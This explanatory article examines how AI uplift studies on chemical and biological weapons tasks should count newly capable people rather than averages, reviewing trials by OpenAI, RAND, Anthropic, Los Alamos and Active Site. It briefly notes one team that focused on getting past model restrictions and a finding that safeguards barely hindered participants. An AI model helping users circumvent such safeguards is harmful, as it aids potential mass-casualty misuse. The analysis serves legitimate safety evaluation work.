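# Measuring how many additional people an AI system makes capable of a hazardous task

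## Average improvement and the number of people who become able

An uplift study measures how much an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give the system to some participants, leave the rest with the tools they would otherwise have, and set everyone the same task. Some studies cover ordinary work such as programming. Others cover tasks that would help a person cause mass harm, and companies consider those results when deciding whether and how to release a model.

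Studies usually report an average, such as how many more points people scored with the AI or how many times as often they succeeded. Judging the danger requires a different quantity, the number of people who can complete the hazardous task with the AI but not without it. This number can be zero when the average gain is large, and it can be large when the average gain is small.

Developers turned to uplift studies partly because cheaper tests no longer reassured them. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, helps to rule out danger only while the model does worse than experts. According to a post published by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, the change came in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether such a model would let an untrained person do anything in a laboratory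 that they couldn't do without it.

Laws have added to the demand for evaluations. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and to laws in New York and California that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Companies have also set their own thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic was already treating several of its models as having that ability by September 2026. The threshold does not specify a success rate or a number of people.

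Biology supplies most of the evidence on hazardous tasks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, and 6 of the 16 studies they discussed were about biology. Researchers have focused on biology because an infectious disease spreads by itself, so one capable person could in principle do enormous damage. Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that technical difficulty is the most common explanation for why nobody has yet started an epidemic on purpose. If that explanation is right, the number of people who can overcome the difficulty matters a great deal.

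### How the experiment works

Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. If they chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might choose the AI, and the comparison would mix the effect of their motivation with the effect of the AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the AI.

The participants without the AI system form the control group, and they usually have internet access. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which reports an early trial with 100 participants, explains why. Testers had already gotten large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to produce hazardous information, but much of that information is also on the internet, so only a comparison could show whether the models added anything.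 Anthropic gives the same reason for its own trials.

What "uplift" means depends on the comparison. In its 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. The same model would presumably show less uplift against the free chatbots of 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so control participants who use the internet may get AI help without looking for it.

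The last elements are the task and the criterion of success, which is an observable result that researchers should fix in advance. The tasks in a desk-based trial are questions, plans or computer work, while people in a hands-on trial carry out tasks in a physical laboratory.

Organizations use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions. Some cover any improvement in human performance, others cover only help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no gain. Using the word does little harm if it means the difference between what people can do with an AI system and what they can do with the tools they would otherwise have, and if that difference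 can be zero or negative.

### Percentage points and ratios

The success rate is the share of a group that completes the task by the stated criterion. Researchers compare the rates with and without AI using either the percentage-point difference, which is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, or the risk ratio, which is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The name "risk ratio" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. If 2 people in 100 succeed with the internet and 6 in 100 succeed with AI, the difference is 4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 3. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices in which the success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.79.

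Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want a ratio to be the main measure of uplift. A ratio has no units, so researchers can set a result in one field beside a result in another, and a layperson understands "five times as much". The trouble is that a ratio throws away the baseline, the success rate without AI, and a head count depends on the baseline. Some invented rates make this plain:

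| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio | Percentage-point difference | Additional able people per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.04 | 400 |
| 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 2 | 20,000 |

The same doubling adds 10,000 people in the first row and 100 in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and they advise researchers to recruit enough participants to detect it. But a fivefold gain from a baseline of 0.01% adds 400 people per million, while a gain of a fifth from a baseline of 10% adds 20,000, and a study sized to detect the fivefold gain could easily miss the gain of a fifth. When the baseline is zero, any gain makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that someone can now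 do what was impossible before. That is reasonable, but the ratio is infinite whether one person in a million becomes able or half the population does.

Unlike the difference, the ratio shows what share of able people are able because of the AI. That share would be four in five in the third row and one in six in the last row.

### Averages that move while the count stands still

Many studies report scores instead of success rates, and a mean score is an even less direct measure of how many people become able to do a task. For example, 100 people might each score 2 out of 10 on a task where only a 10 would work in practice. If AI raises everyone to 4, the mean rises by two points but nobody becomes able to do the task. Five people become able if AI raises their scores to 10 and does nothing for the rest, yet the mean rises by only 0.4 points.

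An AI system can improve average performance on a task without making anyone able to complete it. For its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked 18 critical points, and a mistake at any one of them would make the procedure fail. Participants using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6 critical mistakes on average, and those using Mythos Preview made 4.3. But the best protocol in each group still had two critical mistakes, so the success rate was zero in both. The groups were small (10 and 12 people). The improvement may still be a warning, because people who make about four critical mistakes are closer to success than people who make about seven, and a slightly better model could enable many of them to succeed at once.

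Anthropic's threshold for a notable result in this trial was also an average, fewer than 1.8 critical mistakes per participant. A group could meet that threshold if every participant made one critical mistake and nobody produced a working protocol. A group of 12 would miss it, with an average of 2.7, if four people wrote flawless protocols and the other eight made four critical mistakes each.

OpenAI's 2024 trial comes closer to the second pattern. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI also counted the participants who scored 8 or more, its threshold for increased concern, and found more of them in the AI group on almost every question. Neither the differences in averages nor those in counts were statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence that GPT-4 made anyone capable of the task. Counting the participants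 who passed the threshold was still the right approach, and few studies since have reported such a count as plainly.

The largest study to cover all four kinds of mass-casualty weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN) used average ratings to decide whether there was uplift, rather than a count of the people who became able. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little training write attack plans for Amazon's study of a model it had not yet released. Experts rated the plans, and the researchers recognized "material uplift" only where an average rating rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both for plans that people wrote from scratch with the AI and for plans that they revised with it. Only the radiological plans passed.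 A rule like this guards against noise and detects help that reaches the typical user. But it would miss an AI that turned one plan in 20 from hopeless to excellent and left the others unchanged, because the average would rise by at most 5% of the scale, even though 5% of a million people is 50,000. Paskov and colleagues point out more generally that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behavior rather than average effects.

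### From a rate to a number of people

A head count starts from a reference population, the real-world group to which someone applies a success rate, such as everyone with a science degree. The capable population is the number of people in that group who could complete the task if they tried. Most of them never would try. If N is the size of the reference population, p₀ the success rate without AI and p₁ the success rate with it, then the capable population is N × p₀ without AI and N × p₁ with it, and

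additional capable people = N × (p₁ − p₀).

The number of additional people who become able to do the task is the size of the reference population, N, multiplied by the percentage-point difference between the success rates with and without the AI system. In terms of a risk ratio, R, this is N × p₀ × (R − 1), where p₀ is the success rate without the system, so the ratio can't be converted to a head count unless p₀ is known.

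Righetti uses the relation in his model of bioterrorism, which has three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, about 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and about 200 million others, counting only those who could pay for the equipment. One percent of the people with bachelor's degrees is 200,000 people, more than all those with doctorates. This is why small changes among people with modest training get so much attention.

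The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a criterion for success, a trustworthy baseline and a population like the one researchers tested, all of which are hard to get.

The criterion for success determines what the counted people can do. A person who writes a good protocol may fail to carry it out, as Anthropic acknowledges about its virology trial. The criterion also includes a time limit, and someone who fails in 16 hours or eight weeks might succeed in six months. A trial also covers only one route to a result, and one expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on others.

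Measured baselines can differ widely from what researchers expect. Before their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. If AI doubled the success rate, it would make 188,000 more people per million able at the assumed baseline, but 66,000 at the measured one. The METR post describes the measured baseline as one of the trial's most useful results, because experts had disagreed so widely about what novices can do unaided. Control participants can also distort the baseline by secretly using AI during the trial. This may raise their success rate, which would shrink the difference between the groups and make the estimated number of additional people too low.

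Anyone can multiply by any population size, so a difference measured in a few dozen students can be applied to 20 million other people, and the answer will look just as precise.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Each participant works either with the AI or without it, and nobody can observe how the same person would have done in the other group. Some people would succeed either way and some would fail either way. Others would succeed only with the AI. There may also be people who would succeed only without it, because it would send them down a wrong path. Call the share who succeed only with AI g (gained) and the share who succeed only without it l (lost). Those who succeed either way count in both success rates and drop out of the subtraction, which leaves

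p₁ − p₀ = g − l.

A trial shows only the net change in how many people can do the task. If the success rate rises from 5% to 7%, the AI may have made 2 people in 100 able and misled nobody, or it may have made 7 in 100 able and misled all 5 who would have succeeded alone.

AI systems can mislead the people who use them. In the cloning task of the 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues saw models frequently give participants incorrect sequences and reagents. One of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic said it had proposed technical solutions that "would actually guarantee failure". Neither observation proves that a particular person would have succeeded without the AI, and no trial of this design could prove it.

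An AI can only take success away from people who would have succeeded without it, so the baseline limits how many gains the losses can offset. At a baseline of 0.01%, the losses are at most 100 people per million, so if the rate with AI is far higher, the net and gross figures nearly agree. When the two rates are close, the net and gross figures can differ widely. Even before allowing for chance, success rates of 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it are compatible with an AI that made nobody able, or one that made 5.2% of people able and misled all of the 6.6% who would have succeeded without it.

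The net figure is the right one for the size of the capable population on a given day, but it may be too low over a longer period. Outside a trial, people whom the AI has misled can give up on it and go back to textbooks, while people whom it has helped have no reason to stop using it.

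## Desk-based trials with novices, students and experts

Researchers have run desk-based trials with novices, students and people with doctorates. In most of the recent trials, people did better with AI. It is much harder to tell from the results how many of them became able to do something hazardous.

Experts play two roles in these trials. Sometimes they are a yardstick: they take a test without AI, and researchers compare their scores with those of novices who have AI. In other trials experts are the participants, and researchers want to know whether AI helps them. Novices who reach the yardstick suggest that an AI system can stand in for years of training, and there are a great many novices. Experts who improve come from a much smaller group, but they may start closer to success. (Whether novices or experts matter more for the risk is a separate dispute.)

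An expert's score can't by itself show how many people become able to do a hazardous task. It marks the threshold for that ability only if people with that score can in fact do the task, and none of the researchers below tested this.

Developers also define "expert" differently, so the same person could count as an expert in one company's trial and a non-expert in another's. OpenAI used the word for people with a biology doctorate and professional laboratory experience. Anthropic recruits biologists and chemists with doctorates for similar trials and sometimes calls them non-experts, because they have no background in weapons or in defense against them.

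### The trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial in which teams planned a biological attack. Some teams had one of two language models as well as the internet, and others had only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks, more time than participants had in any later trial described here. Judges rated how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI professionals, the plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. The research institute RAND, which employed the researchers, concluded that the models of the time "did not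 measurably change the risk of such an attack".

These averages don't show how many people became capable of the task, and they obscure one exceptional team. That team concentrated on getting past the models' restrictions and got the highest score in the trial. Its score may have been luck, since it was only one team. The researchers conceded, in a passage quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that their method is sensitive to who is on each team.

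OpenAI also published its trial with GPT-4 in January 2024. The average gain described above was larger for the 50 experts than for the 50 students, but the two groups used different models, so this doesn't by itself show that AI helps experts more. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25.

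The gains were not statistically significant, partly because OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Researchers who test many outcomes are likely to find a few differences by chance, so they require stronger evidence for each. OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison.

In the trial, GPT-4 raised the students' scores on two of the five tasks to the level of experts who worked without AI.

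OpenAI's count of participants who scored 8 or more is the closest this early work comes to a head count, but OpenAI made it separately for each task. Only a 10 represented success in principle, and on four of the five tasks very few people scored even a 9. OpenAI also based each task on a different biological agent so that no participant would learn a whole process. Because of this sensible precaution, even a person who scored well on all five tasks would not have had a complete plan, so nobody can tell from the results how many people became newly capable.

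Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their conclusions, because RAND had tested only writing a plan and OpenAI only finding information. Desk-based trials don't test laboratory work, so finding no uplift doesn't show that AI is useless in a laboratory, nor does finding a lot of uplift show that anyone can do the work.

### Novices who outscore experts

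The models of 2025 produced much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested two groups of novices on eight sets of tasks. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico") and involved knowledge that can serve both good and harmful ends ("dual-use"). The study defined a novice as someone with little to no experience of complex biological experiments.

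Ten of the participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, each alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. They did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The time limit was an hour and a half for most of the multiple-choice questions and 13 hours for the longest task.

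Four of the eight sets had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test of practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better than novices with AI on a test of molecular biology methods, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%.

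These scores look low because the tests are marked strictly. A question could list 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counted as right only if it picked out every true one. Someone guessing at random would get about 6% of even the shortest questions right, so the novices without AI did little better than guessing on the virology test.

The comparison with experts was not quite fair, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices had up to 90. Extra time can't explain the whole result, since the novices without AI also had it and gained almost nothing from it. But experts know what to look up, and with 90 minutes they might well have outscored the novices who used AI on some of these tests.

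Novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On the molecular biology test, the AI alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the AI alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the best model alone scored 21.1% and novices with AI scored 27.8%. This result is somewhat suspect because a few participants had found questions from that test online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for it early.

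The finding that people lower the AI's score can be interpreted in two ways. First, the trial may understate what novices could achieve. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score better, so novices could improve by learning to trust it more, with no change to the model. Second, a desk-based trial may partly measure the AI instead of the person, because a language model can write the answers itself. About 80% of the participants with AI asked it for the answer directly, and one wrote afterward that they had been finding answers more than learning the principles. A person who copies a correct answer gets the same score as one who understands it, but may be less able to use it.

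### A fourfold gain from a low base

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it.

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a risk ratio. The odds of a right answer are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.053, and at 17% they are 0.205, about four times as high. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, which made it about 3.4 times as high. The two ratios are close when both rates are low, but the gap between them grows quickly as the rates rise. In the study's most dramatic result, the average score on one coding task rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. That is 4.7 times as high, but the same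 rates give an odds ratio of about 17. Working back from a ratio to a number of people therefore requires knowing which kind of ratio it is.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots, argues that the headline fourfold gain sounds impressive but is a rise from 5% to 17%, which leaves the novices' absolute competence low. The post is a weak source, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. For the same reason, a ratio can't be used to estimate how many additional people become capable unless the baseline is also known.

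The study's own data partly resolve this. The gains are also large in absolute terms, at 23 percentage points on the virology test and 31 on the test about human pathogens. A score of 17% doesn't clearly show incompetence on questions this hard, since experts got only 22.2% of the virology questions right. The expert scores give a reader some idea of what a low score means, even though the time limits were unequal.

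The data don't show what the novices could do with their better scores. The 17% is the share of answers that were correct, not the share of novices who succeeded. Every novice might have answered about a sixth of the questions correctly, or a few might have got most of them right and the rest almost none. If the ten novices who answered most of the questions are typical, a gain of 12 percentage points across a million people would mean that they answer somewhat more questions correctly on average, not that 120,000 of them become newly able.

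The coding tasks are closer to pass-or-fail. About 15 people attempted each one, but Zhang and colleagues report average scores, not how many people finished. On one of the three tasks in the coding benchmark, nobody scored any points, with or without AI.

The longest task, a virology design problem that took up to 13 hours, is the most important for judging risk because it resembles a whole project. AI made no detectable difference to scores, which averaged 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. *Novice Uplift?* treats this as the study's central weakness, since it considers this the only plausibly dangerous task. Zhang and colleagues reasonably explain the result by pointing out that they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. One participant without AI wrote that a chatbot seemed less necessary for this task than for others. The result is therefore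 weak evidence of how much AI would help a novice who had to find the right paper alone. The researchers also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

The same dispute affects the study's finding on safeguards. In their written notes, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' restrictions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered anyone. The blog post argues that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a safeguard, which seems right for many of them.

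Zhang and colleagues write that "the pool of people is growing" who could find enough rare knowledge to attempt to misuse biology. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, said in presenting the study that AI can in some cases compress years of biological study into hours. The trial supports a narrower claim, that people with no training can now answer difficult questions that used to require it. The pool may well be growing, but the study did not estimate how large it was before or is now.

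### Experts who improve and still fail

Anthropic has run a series of trials with PhD-level participants and reports them in its system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that it publishes with each model. Zhang and colleagues write that its earlier trials with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the stricter safeguards Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

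The virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, described above, measured both how many critical mistakes participants made and whether they completed the task. The average number of critical mistakes fell from 6.6 to 4.3, but nobody wrote a working protocol. Only two participants made fewer than four critical mistakes, so few were close to succeeding.

Even the fall in the average is uncertain. Ten biologists who used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, made 5.6 critical mistakes on average, one fewer than the ten who later used the newer Opus 4.6. That gap probably reflects differences between small groups of people and in their conditions (the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, and the later groups had three), rather than a worse model. If so, some of the 2.3-mistake drop from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview may also be noise. Anthropic does report that the Mythos Preview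 group did significantly better than people with only the internet, though the Mythos Preview group had just six people.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times without a biologist. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical mistakes, slightly fewer than the biologists made with the same model. Although the biologists had doctorates, they added no more to the AI's work than Zhang's novices did on most tests.

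For a different trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a criterion much closer to a head count. Ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders had found even one plan both credible and substantially improved by the model, so a single success that an average could hide would have counted. No plan met the criterion, and the graders found technical gaps in even the best ones.

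All ten participants had the AI, so the trial had no control group. This didn't affect the count, because none of them succeeded and so the AI hadn't made any of them capable of the task. If one had succeeded, Anthropic would have had to rely on the graders' opinion of whether that person could have done it without the AI.

In June 2026, Anthropic gave the same kind of task to five teams of three, this time with the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, a person with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but all five plans had critical gaps. Anthropic also had ten chemists with doctorates each plan a chemical attack alone, seven with the model and three with only the internet. It found significant uplift for the chemists with the model compared with the other three. It judged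 some of the plans plausible on paper, though they depended on untested physics and on a scale of production that the model couldn't help the chemists reach. The card doesn't give a success rate for either group.

A plan fails if any one step fails, so by the strictest criterion nobody in these trials became newly capable of the task. The groups were far too small to show that the real rate is close to zero. The trials do show that people can report a great deal of help, and graders can confirm much of it, without any change in the number of workable plans.

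Anthropic also asks specialists in biological and chemical defense to develop attack scenarios with each model and rate how much it helped, from 0 to 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a median rating of 2 from the biologists, which stands for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave the model a 3 and another gave it a 0. The specialists judged their scenarios largely feasible, a success missing from the other trials. But Anthropic assumes that such experts could find a credible route without AI, so they don't count as additional people the model makes capable. AI may still make them more dangerous by saving them time, which a head count doesn't measure.

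### Generalists against specialists

Two of Anthropic's exercises gave AI to every participant and used specialists as the benchmark for generalists. The task was defensive: protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each biologist worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled at using language models.

In the exercise for Mythos 5, three of the six biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had removed the advantage of specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

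Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialists and three generalists, and this time the specialists did slightly better. Graders still couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Only five or six biologists took part in each exercise, so the change in which group did better means very little, but the gap between the groups was small both times.

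Because there was no control group, nobody knows how large the gap would have been without AI. Seven of the nine participants in the second exercise said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. If they were right, this is the closest any of Anthropic's trials comes to counting the people a model made newly capable, but the count relies on the participants' own opinion, and the task concerned a plan to protect a crop.

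People are not very good judges of which users a model helps most. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them warned that users may not notice its errors outside their own field. Later results support the warning. In the chemical tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise benefited more from the model. With Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors into their plans.

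Zhang's novices had the same difficulty. When they used AI and said they were 100% confident in an answer, they scored only about 45% on average. A confident mistake in a laboratory can ruin every step that follows, whereas on a test it affects only one question. This may partly explain why Hong and colleagues found no higher success rate with AI when novices had to do the work by hand.

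## Hands-on laboratory trials with novices

In a hands-on trial, researchers can check a physical result, such as whether the cells a participant worked with are alive, instead of grading an answer. Few organizations have run such trials, because the trials require a laboratory, safety staff and a lot of the participants' time. Two teams have published detailed results, and both compared novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet.

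### The Los Alamos pilot

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five to use only the internet.

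Participants had to get common laboratory bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Everyone received the same materials and equipment. The work took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's. People who failed could try once more. At the end, an instrument tested for the protein.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. But the instrument detected the protein in samples from only three people with AI and two without. Depending on the criterion, the AI group led by two people (40 percentage points) or one (20 percentage points).

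Ten people are too few to show whether the AI affected these results. Five people made the protein, three in one group and two in the other, which is as close to an even split as five allows. The gap on the first attempt is only slightly better evidence. If the AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

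Another problem with the success rates is that staff helped people who got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt, so that everyone would get as far as possible. That is sensible in a pilot, since it shows where people run into trouble, but it means the rates describe novices with an expert at hand. The internet group's rate therefore can't serve as a baseline for novices working alone. A bigger trial of the same kind would have the same problem.

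The pilot was more useful as a test of the study design. The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and talk, but volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 seemed to solve these problems, although its long answers slowed people down. The task was also too easy. Most of the internet group finished it, which left little room for the AI to help.

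Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, and suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit or mislabeled samples. This would make uplift easier to detect, but it would also make the baseline partly artificial, and estimating how many more people become capable requires a realistic baseline. They also argue that studies like theirs should put less effort into statistical significance and more into describing how people use the AI and where they go wrong. Such descriptions could help developers prevent misuse, but nobody can use them to calculate how many people become capable.

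In the paper, the researchers call their results "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring". Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran the project with OpenAI, makes a slightly stronger claim in its summary, that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", but the paper's wording fits the evidence better.

### The design of the Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 participants, about 15 times as many as the pilot had. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, provided part of the funding. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

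Participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, so many were new to laboratory work but not to biology. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing the study. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, 156 hours in all.

The trial had five tasks: accurate pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, cloning, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The researchers called cell culture, cloning, and virus production the core tasks because making a virus from scratch would require all three.

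Participants received only goals. They had to find a method, work out which equipment it required and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff taught them only safety, so they didn't get the kind of help that the Los Alamos volunteers had. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to start with pipetting and succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production.

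The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block hazardous exchanges, so participants may have gotten help that ordinary users would not. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group, so the course can't explain a difference between the groups.

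The other 76 people could use search engines, videos, scientific papers and textbooks. They could read online forums but not post in them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines show. Four of the 76 later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them from the analysis changed none of the conclusions.

The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI, because two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them. A scientist who expected AI to help, or hoped it wouldn't, therefore couldn't favor one group.

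Hong and colleagues also pre-registered the trial, putting their main outcome on record before it began. This was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They settled the details of the analysis later, but before they learned who was in which group. They therefore couldn't pick whichever comparison turned out to be most striking.

After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the passing mark for virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They still didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't have picked a mark that favored one group. But the number of people who count as able depends partly on this late decision, which could only increase it.

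### How many people succeeded

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had also set a milestone for most tasks, a partial result they would record even if the person never finished the task. The table shows how many people met each criterion.

| Task | Completed with AI (of 77) | Completed without AI (of 76) | Reached milestone with AI | Reached milestone without AI |
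|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | – | – |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 58 | 49 |
| Cloning | 12 | 14 | 22 | 18 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | – | – |

The AI group did better on every task except cloning. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). None of the differences was statistically significant. With so few successes on the core sequence, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

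These rates include 25 people who dropped out or missed more than four sessions. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. These higher rates may be a better guide to how determined people would do, since someone who quit might have succeeded if they had continued. But people may have kept attending because their work was going well, so this comparison is no longer purely between randomly assigned groups.

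AI also made people faster. Half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, compared with about day 45 for the internet group. People with AI typically needed three attempts instead of four. Some of the additional people who succeeded with AI might therefore have succeeded without it in week nine or ten, in which case the AI only saved them time.

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group, and the exception was the last step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17 steps.

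The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps aren't independent tests. Anyone who finishes a task has passed all the steps before it, so a group that gets more people started is likely to stay ahead for several steps. The first step in each task was only to report having begun. Another was to request the correct materials, and a later reanalysis found that this step overstated people's progress. The step results are decent evidence that AI helped novices start and get further, but weaker evidence that it made anyone able to finish.

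### How participants used the AI

People in the AI group wrote an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded at least one image. Some people hardly used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Heavier users weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the researchers to check.

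When the researchers asked at the end what had helped, both groups named YouTube most often, ahead of any individual AI model. The comparison slightly favors YouTube, because people could split their answers among models from three companies, while every video counted toward YouTube. People with AI also used the models more than any one website. Still, they kept going back to videos even though they had some of the best AI systems of the time in every session. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may be a better way to learn things like sterile technique or what healthy cells look like.

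The AI was more useful for some tasks than for others. In cell culture, participants got workable step-by-step instructions from it. In cloning, participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without it, but they weren't noticeably quicker to request the right materials.

Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, people with AI came to think that it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difficulty of the work alone doesn't explain the change. Slightly more of the people without AI completed the core tasks, despite their belief that it would have helped. This gap between opinions and results is a reason for caution about trials without a control group, such as Anthropic's crop-protection exercise, in which most participants said they couldn't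 have done the task without the model.

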